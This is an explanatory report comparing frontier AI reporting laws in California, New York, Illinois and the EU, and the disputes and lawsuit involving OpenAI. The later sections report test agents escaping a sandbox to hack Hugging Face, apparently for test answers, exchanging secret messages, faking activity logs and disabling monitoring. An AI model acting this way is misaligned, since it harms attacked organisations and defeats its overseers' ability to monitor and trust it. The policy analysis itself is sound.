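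California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois act's duties start a year later. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

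The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

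The AI Act is written more broadly. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in some other way to the Commission that it complies.

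The table compares the four regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework from 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500m | Same | Same | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
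| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California | Summary of training data; safety summaries where they help to manage risk |
| Sent confidentially | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework; report on each model; incident reports |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general receives incident reports too | European AI Office |
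| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who investigates and enforces | Emergency office reviews reports; attorney general sues | New office reviews reports; attorney general sues | Agency and attorney general review reports; attorney general sues | Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
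| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for risk staff; anonymous internal channel | No rules in the act; general state law applies | Similar to California | EU whistleblower law; signatories promise not to retaliate |

### Large developers and the rest

In the state laws, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only large developers must publish a safety framework,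 summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use.

The fines also apply only to large developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could train a very capable model and stay below the revenue threshold. If it concealed an incident, it would violate SB 53 but face no fine under the act.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so the same laboratory would have to meet the AI Act's safety duties once it offered the model in Europe. But a threshold this low covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper, including some well behind the frontier, though the AI Office can exempt those.

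### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA's database of AI laws). New York and Illinois use the same four.

The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If foreign spies copied a leading model's weights, its developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws unless someone was killed or injured as a result. Under the EU's code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

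The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report a smaller disaster of the same kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon that injured 20 people.

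In the third kind of incident, a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury to at least one person.

Only the fourth kind requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. If a model doing ordinary programming work switched off the software that records its actions and inserted false records, the developer would have to report this if it showed that increase in risk. But the developer makes that judgement first, and an official who never receives a report can't easily question it.

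These definitions leave out many events that a regulator would want to know about. A model could escape its test environment, break into another company's computers and steal data without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. SB 53 would not require a report of this unless the damage was catastrophic. Earlier drafts covered more incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists concessions to the bill's opponents, including a change that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

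The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. It applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm has already occurred, so the rule mostly covers cases where someone has been hurt and others are still in danger.

Aviation's confidential reporting system is useful largely because pilots report near misses. A narrow definition of what must be reported avoids a flood of defensive reports like those American banks file, but there are so few frontier developers that California could ask for many more reports without overwhelming its officials.

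### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California's deadline is 15 days after a developer "discovers" an incident, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its engineers finished a long investigation. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended text of RAISE, prevents this by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test.

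From January 2027, a company operating in all three states will in practice have to report within 72 hours, because the same event triggers all three duties. The shorter deadline won't add any reportable events, because all three states define them identically.

The state laws also require little detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether internal use of a model was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. A developer that omitted something as important as what Cruise left out could therefore more easily claim that its statement was complete, though it would still risk a fine if the omission made the statement materially misleading.

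Signatories to the EU's code must report much more. They have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures, so the AI Office can check later whether the company did what it promised.

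### Risks from models before release

Developers often use their newest models for months before selling them, for example to write software or run experiments. A model that tried to escape its controls could therefore do damage before the public knew it existed. To address this, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate report summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. In New York and Illinois, developers can use a different schedule only if officials agree.

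Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for these summaries. Developers and members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. It also requires a summary only of "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that rarely assessed its internal models would have little to send. The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage risk from internal use. A company that promised quarterly assessments in its framework and did none would break the law, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks.

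The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public. Secrecy has a good justification, since a detailed account of how a model got around its controls could help an attacker or a competitor. But it makes the emergency office the only outside reader. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but has no such provision for the summaries. New York's arrangement is better, because its new office can pass on both kinds of document and must consider sending them to the attorney general, the official who can sue.

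From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Equivalent reports start in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029. These reports must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security.

Anonymity may encourage companies to be candid, as it does pilots, but it also prevents the public from shaming a particular company. If California received two incident reports in a year, the office might have to publish only the number and type of incidents to avoid revealing which companies were involved. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because dangerous events might not have happened, might have fallen outside the definition, or might not have been reported. The office doesn't have to say how many internal-use summaries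 it received, so outsiders couldn't tell from its report whether developers were sending them.

### How a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the developer would then apply, its protection of model weights, and its use of outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow its framework, whereas no regulator could enforce the promises companies made at Seoul.

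The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Suppose the framework requires an outside laboratory to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it breaks its framework, and if it then publishes a report saying it followed the framework, it commits a second violation. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company wouldn't violate it by relying on a sensible test that turned out to be wrong.

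But the company also decides what the framework requires. According to the Assembly committee, the law sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company could promise four weeks of outside testing for every model, or only to consult outside experts when it sees fit. Both promises would address the required subject, but a cautious lawyer would recommend the second because only the first gives the attorney general something definite to enforce.

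Under California's SB 53, a company can change its safety framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that had promised to pause under certain conditions, as Anthropic once did, could drop the promise shortly before those conditions arose. The justification would have to be honest, and critics could compare the two versions, but SB 53 gives no official the power to reject the change. New York's law requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording may make vague frameworks easier to challenge, but companies there can still choose and revise their own commitments.

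Under SB 53, developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require them to send it to anyone.

In the EU, the code limits this freedom by setting minimum standards. Signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. Kodama and Chen report that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, and that they may need versions of the model with few safeguards. The AI Office receives the full framework and can judge it against those standards, so the regulator has more to work with than in California. The public sees less than in California,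 since signatories publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk.

### Who can look behind the reports?

California's emergency office must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model and doesn't require it to follow up. The attorney general can use general powers to subpoena documents, but someone has to suspect a violation first, and the attorney general's staff would need enough expertise to know what to request.

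New York has more room to expand oversight because its new office can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, such as information on what a company did after an incident. Large developers will fund the office through a yearly charge. Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York or Illinois, they must also file a statement of their owners and contact details, and renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. This requirement resembles a licence, except that neither state can refuse the filing on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges.

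The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents from a developer, question its answers, and evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to a newspaper. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

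California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they report a violation, which could include a breach of the company's framework. An engineer outside the safety team who saw a serious danger that broke no rule would have weaker protection. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before the bill passed. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law protects workers who report legal violations or substantial dangers to public safety. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it helps only employees whose contracts come under EU law, and many of the people who train and test the leading models work in California. None of these laws offers whistleblowers the kind of reward that the SEC pays.

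### What the fines would cost a large developer

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. New York's and Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.015 per cent.

The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California would have to prove 600 violations, each penalised at the maximum, to match that amount.

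Suppose this company's framework requires a week of tests before release, and the new model would bring in an extra $2 million a day. Skipping the tests would earn the company $14 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, a $1 million fine would leave it $13 million ahead. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $200,000.

That calculation leaves out several other costs. One bad decision could lead to several violations if the company also published a false report and concealed an incident, although SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. It has no rule like the one in the statute that Cruise broke, which treated every day of non-compliance as a separate violation. If a court found that a developer had lied about safety, the developer could also lose customers, and the finding could help people who were suing it over the same conduct. SB 53 leaves other legal duties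 and remedies in place.

Restrictions on sales could matter much more than any of these fines. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the $20 billion, two months without sales there would cost about $670 million, more than the maximum fine. The Commission might hesitate to use this power because European businesses would lose access to the model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. RAISE originally barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that rule.

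### Is transparency the right place to start?

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report (Bommasani et al.) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 adopted much of the report's advice.

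Supporters of this approach argue that nobody yet knows which safety rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that people may get hurt if they wait. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

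A free-market think tank and researchers who want stronger oversight both support the idea, which is some evidence that it has broad appeal. But the Carnegie report does not independently support the California experts, because Singer worked on both.

The argument about speed is persuasive for technical requirements. If a legislature had specified safety tests in 2023, many would be useless for evaluating current models. The speed argument is a much weaker reason for small fines or a narrow definition of an incident, because a duty to report stolen weights would not go out of date when the next model came out.

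Critics can point to the changes that weakened SB 53 in the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, the bill's authors removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. The committee, which had unanimously approved an earlier version, called the result "very light-touch".

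Without the concessions, there might have been no law at all. Anthropic supported the bill, but several business groups still opposed it or wanted further changes, and the governor had vetoed its predecessor. Once a law exists, legislators can add to it, as Illinois did by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028.

But the case for starting with transparency depends on whether the reports contain useful evidence. Near misses are among the most valuable things a developer could disclose if the purpose is to learn which risks are real before writing stricter rules, and SB 53 leaves most of them out. A legislature that waits for evidence from this system could mistake a lack of reports for a lack of danger. The Carnegie report accepts part of this criticism, arguing that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity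 to evaluate models.

The strongest argument for transparency first therefore supports a broader reporting duty than California's. New York could probably move toward one soonest, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements without a new law.

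## What has happened when the AI reporting laws were tested?

Two weaknesses in California's SB 53, loosely worded safety frameworks and a narrow definition of an incident, led to two disputes involving OpenAI within seven months of the law taking effect. A lawsuit followed the second dispute, even though a state official had said OpenAI had nothing to report.

### A disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework

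On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model to reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had publicised xAI's missed deadline, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so omitting required safeguards would be a violation even if the model never harmed anyone.

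OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. Fortune wrote that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, but SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a fine that large would require more than one violation.

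Neither the attorney general nor any court is known to have ruled on the complaint. A similar dispute could arise over any framework, because the company that writes an unclear sentence is also the first to interpret it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule, so a company could benefit from its own poor drafting. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons, as the law allows.

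### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

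The attack involved hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model that each carry out a long task without supervision. OpenAI let METR investigate, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the findings. Around 1,200 agents discovered a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

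Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. This was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of incident. The remaining kind covers deception by a model, and an event must meet all three of its main requirements.

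| Part of the definition | Evidence that the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their logs and sent secret messages | They may simply have used every available means to pass the test |
| The deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it | The test measured hacking ability | OpenAI had told the models to hack and removed their usual filters |
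| The event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents took part in an attack that no person had ordered | No injuries and limited financial loss |

Arnold and Llerena examined these parts in July and found all of them uncertain. They didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs METR described in August remove much of that doubt, because an agent that falsifies the record of its actions is harder for its developer to monitor, even if its main aim was to pass a test.

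SB 53 excludes deception only when the developer designed the test to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, not whether they would falsify their logs. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but that interpretation is too broad. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably meets this part of the definition.

The last part is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law counts as a catastrophe. But the law's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

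On the evidence available by the end of August, the case that OpenAI had a duty to report looks at least as strong as the case against. But a competent lawyer could still have advised OpenAI that it had none, and a company in doubt has good reason to take that advice.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

California's emergency office had already decided that the duty did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings later that month, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

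The timing would have been a problem even if everyone had agreed on the definition. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by early August, when the public knew little about how the agents had behaved. Arnold and Llerena argue that such laws work in the wrong order, because officials often need an investigation to establish whether a model deceived anyone but may have no reason to investigate until they receive a report.

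A report might not have told officials much anyway, because SB 53 requires so little detail that OpenAI's voluntary announcement had already covered most of it. Arnold and Llerena wanted more specific information, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it had warned the victims.

A spokesperson for the emergency office later defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is sensible to exclude routine incidents such as phishing emails and stolen laptops, because an office that collected reports of all of them could miss something important. A law could exclude these and still require a report when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, which is much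 rarer and more serious.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, raised a broader worry at the hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She could find out little about compliance because the emergency office keeps developers' risk summaries confidential and didn't owe legislators its first yearly report until 2027. Her remark isn't evidence that companies were breaking the law.

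Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it to KQED in July as a strong law that still needed work. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in showing that he had been right. His claim is plausible, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. However, the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did, too.

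OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for SB 53 to be stronger. They may have changed their minds about the danger. OpenAI would also gain commercially from a broader reporting duty, since it had already taken the bad publicity for its own incidents and its rivals would have to disclose theirs. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. Meta has since disclosed an incident. Other developers may have had none, or may have had some and not disclosed them.

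### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without an incident report. He opened a formal investigation into the attack, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

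On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. But California could have brought both claims even if SB 53 had never passed.

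The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 bans, which includes breaking a published framework and misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The state may prefer the older laws partly because it can ask for much more under them.

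The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint's evidence includes two recent publications by OpenAI. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

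The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which may make the others sound more like that attack than they were. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number is OpenAI's own count of lost control and doesn't mean 80 cyberattacks have been confirmed. Some of the 80 could have been brief escapes that affected nobody outside the company. The public can't judge without more detail, which the complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state.

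OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

This complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the suit does not name them. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But careless testing across the industry would be a reason to sue more companies, and it would not make OpenAI's testing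 safe.

### What California could win

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models by requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

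The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If the court counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be hundreds of times larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each of the company's misleading communications as a separate violation.

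The nuisance claim could be harder to prove. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and Hugging Face is a single company. The state answers that unsafe testing threatens anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. OpenAI can respond that hacking tests have considerable social value because they help a developer discover what a model can do before releasing it. It can also argue that it has already fixed the problem, although its October report on disabled monitoring weakens that argument.

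California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million over paint in old houses, in a case that began in 2000. If the suit against OpenAI takes even a quarter of that time, the company will have replaced the models in question several times by the time it ends. A preliminary order or a settlement could come much sooner. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

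### What companies may learn about candour

OpenAI disclosed far more about the Hugging Face attack than any state official said it had to. Some of its research then appeared in a complaint against it. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that publishing less is safest, as we would expect when companies get no legal protection for admitting failures. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't.

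The case only partly supports that conclusion. OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack secret for long, because Hugging Face had announced it first and law enforcement might well have traced it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, and California did not include them in the suit. California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to the complaint, the company responded to the subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages about a selection of incidents. A company could therefore draw the opposite lesson, that it gets into trouble by disclosing only part of what it knows.

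Each lesson is probably right for a different kind of incident. If a victim already knows about an attack, the developer is likely to fare better with a full and early account than with an incomplete one. But it may still fare better by staying silent if nobody outside the company knows. Most of OpenAI's 80 losses of control seem to have been unknown outside the company, and the state learned the number from its own investigation, which followed a highly public attack. It has no comparable figure for developers that have not been in the news.

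A count like this can also penalise the wrong company. OpenAI could report more than 80 losses of control only because it had looked for them. A developer with weaker monitoring might honestly report three. If only large counts lead to lawsuits, companies have a reason to monitor their agents less. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in laws that require a company to report on its risk assessments but set no minimum standard for them. California could reduce the problem by requiring every large developer to monitor its internal agents to a set standard and report each serious loss of control.

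Arnold and Llerena also suggest ways to make a broader duty easier to accept. A developer could send a short notice while it is still dealing with an incident, then a full report later. Companies could combine less serious incidents in regular, anonymous summaries, with fast deadlines only for emergencies. They recommend giving officials the power to update the definition as they learn which events matter, and to investigate when a report omits something important. These proposals would help most if the same rules covered every frontier developer, so that a candid company was not the only one with incidents on record.

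### Victims who hear about it late

When someone steals a company's data, the company often has to tell the people affected. In 2002, California became the first American state to require this. KQED points out that developers have no equivalent duty to tell the public when one of their models escapes. SB 53's incident reports go to a state office, and the act does not require a developer to warn an organisation attacked by its model.

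In the Hugging Face case this made little difference, since the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but other victims may not notice so soon. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents took over a German website. The complaint against OpenAI says the company's agents also got into foreign government databases with sensitive health information. According to IBTimes UK, the state says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

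OpenAI said in the autumn that it had notified the organisations affected, but nobody had set it a deadline. A delay matters most to the victim, which can't change stolen passwords or warn its own users until it knows about the intrusion. The developer is often the only one that can link a strange event on somebody else's network to a test on its own network. A duty to warn the victim within a few days of making that link would be narrow and take little effort to meet, and it would not require anyone to decide whether the event had increased catastrophic risk.

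Such a duty would also help regulators check what developers report. Once a hospital or a government department knows that an AI agent has been in its systems, it can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, so the developer can no longer decide alone what the public learns.

### No fine so far

By early December 2026, no fine under a frontier AI reporting law had become public in the United States or the European Union. California had not announced a case under SB 53. New York and Illinois could not have brought one, because their laws do not take effect until January 2027. New York's new enforcement office will start with the same incident definition that left California's officials without a report on the Hugging Face attack.

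American officials have relied on older, more general laws instead. The coalition of 15 states cited consumer protection and data privacy. In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. These laws cover false promises about safety well enough, but they don't give officials regular information about what happens inside a laboratory. Officials can act only after they hear about a problem, and in this case they heard from the victim and then from OpenAI.

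The EU's rules fit the attack better. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. The code lists cyberattacks as an example and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one. It is also unclear how far the code covers unreleased models, although at least one of the models in the attack was a version of GPT-5.6, not the secret model.

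The European Commission gained its power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, the month after the attack, and quick results are unlikely. Its first three fines under the Digital Services Act each came 19 to 28 months after it opened the case. At that pace, a case opened against a frontier developer on the first day of the new power would lead to a fine between March and December 2028.

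## What would compulsory audits of frontier AI developers need?

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and three researchers it invited to investigate. OpenAI chose which dates they could study, and the researchers agreed not to pursue some questions. A compulsory audit could take those choices away from the developer. That would depend on what the auditor could examine, who hired the auditor, and what happened after a bad result.

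### What an auditor could examine

An auditor could test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The simplest way is to send the model questions and read its answers, but developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal may only show that this training works. To find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards, the auditor needs a version without them, and perhaps permission to retrain it.

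To test the safeguards themselves, an auditor needs the product as customers use it, including its filters, its instructions and the tools it can operate. A company can change any of these without changing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "configuration drift". If a company relaxes a filter a week after an audit, the audit no longer describes what customers are using. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the tested version matches the released one, and be told about later changes.

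A security audit covers how well the company protects its model weights and research. The auditor needs to inspect internal networks and data centres, because a company can guard its public product carefully but leave its training systems exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

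To check whether a company follows its own safety framework, an auditor mostly needs access to documents and staff. The auditor would read test records and release decisions, then ask staff whether their work matches them. This could reveal a skipped test, but if a sentence in the framework is ambiguous, like the one in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would still have to decide what the company promised.

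An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company, because a developer usually has many models at once, including research versions and previews for selected customers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing power and makes decisions. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed that model and found nothing wrong.

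### Four levels of assurance

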